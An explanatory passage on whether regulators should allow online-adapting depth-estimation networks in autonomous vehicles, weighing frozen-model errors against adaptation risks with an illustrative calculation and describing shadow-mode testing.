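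The FDA expects a manufacturer to test each change against criteria set in advance, and a hospital can often supply confirmed diagnoses for those tests. But a vehicle in a new forest has only the depths its sensors can measure to test against. The FDA's approach therefore suits nightly retraining better than updates on every frame.

### The case for allowing adaptation

Freezing a depth network's weights doesn't make it safe. MADNet made large errors on KITTI's roads while frozen, as did Depth Anything V2 in the Brisbane forests. A regulator who allows only fixed weights in such places keeps a model that behaves reproducibly but is known to make large errors.

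The balance between the two risks depends on how often the vehicle is somewhere new. Suppose a frozen model makes dangerous errors on 0.1% of frames in familiar places and 2% in new ones, and adaptation changes these rates to 0.2% and 0.5%. With these made-up figures, adaptation is safer overall once more than about 6% of frames come from new places. A road vehicle on a fixed route might never reach that share, while a forest robot could pass it on its first day.

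The calculation doesn't account for how errors cluster. Errors from continuous adaptation can persist for many frames, and a run of wrong distances to the same tree is more dangerous than the same number scattered over a drive. The calculation also leaves out the alternatives to adaptation. The vehicle could slow down, carry lidar, run a better frozen model or stay out of the forest, and adaptation should be compared with the best of these.

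A manufacturer can gather evidence about an adapting model before letting it influence how a vehicle drives. The vehicle drives on its frozen model and ordinary sensors while an adapting copy runs in the background, with no influence on the steering or brakes. Both versions estimate the distance to trees, which lidar later measures. From the log, the manufacturer can determine which version was closer, how often adaptation increased the error, and by how much on the worst frames.
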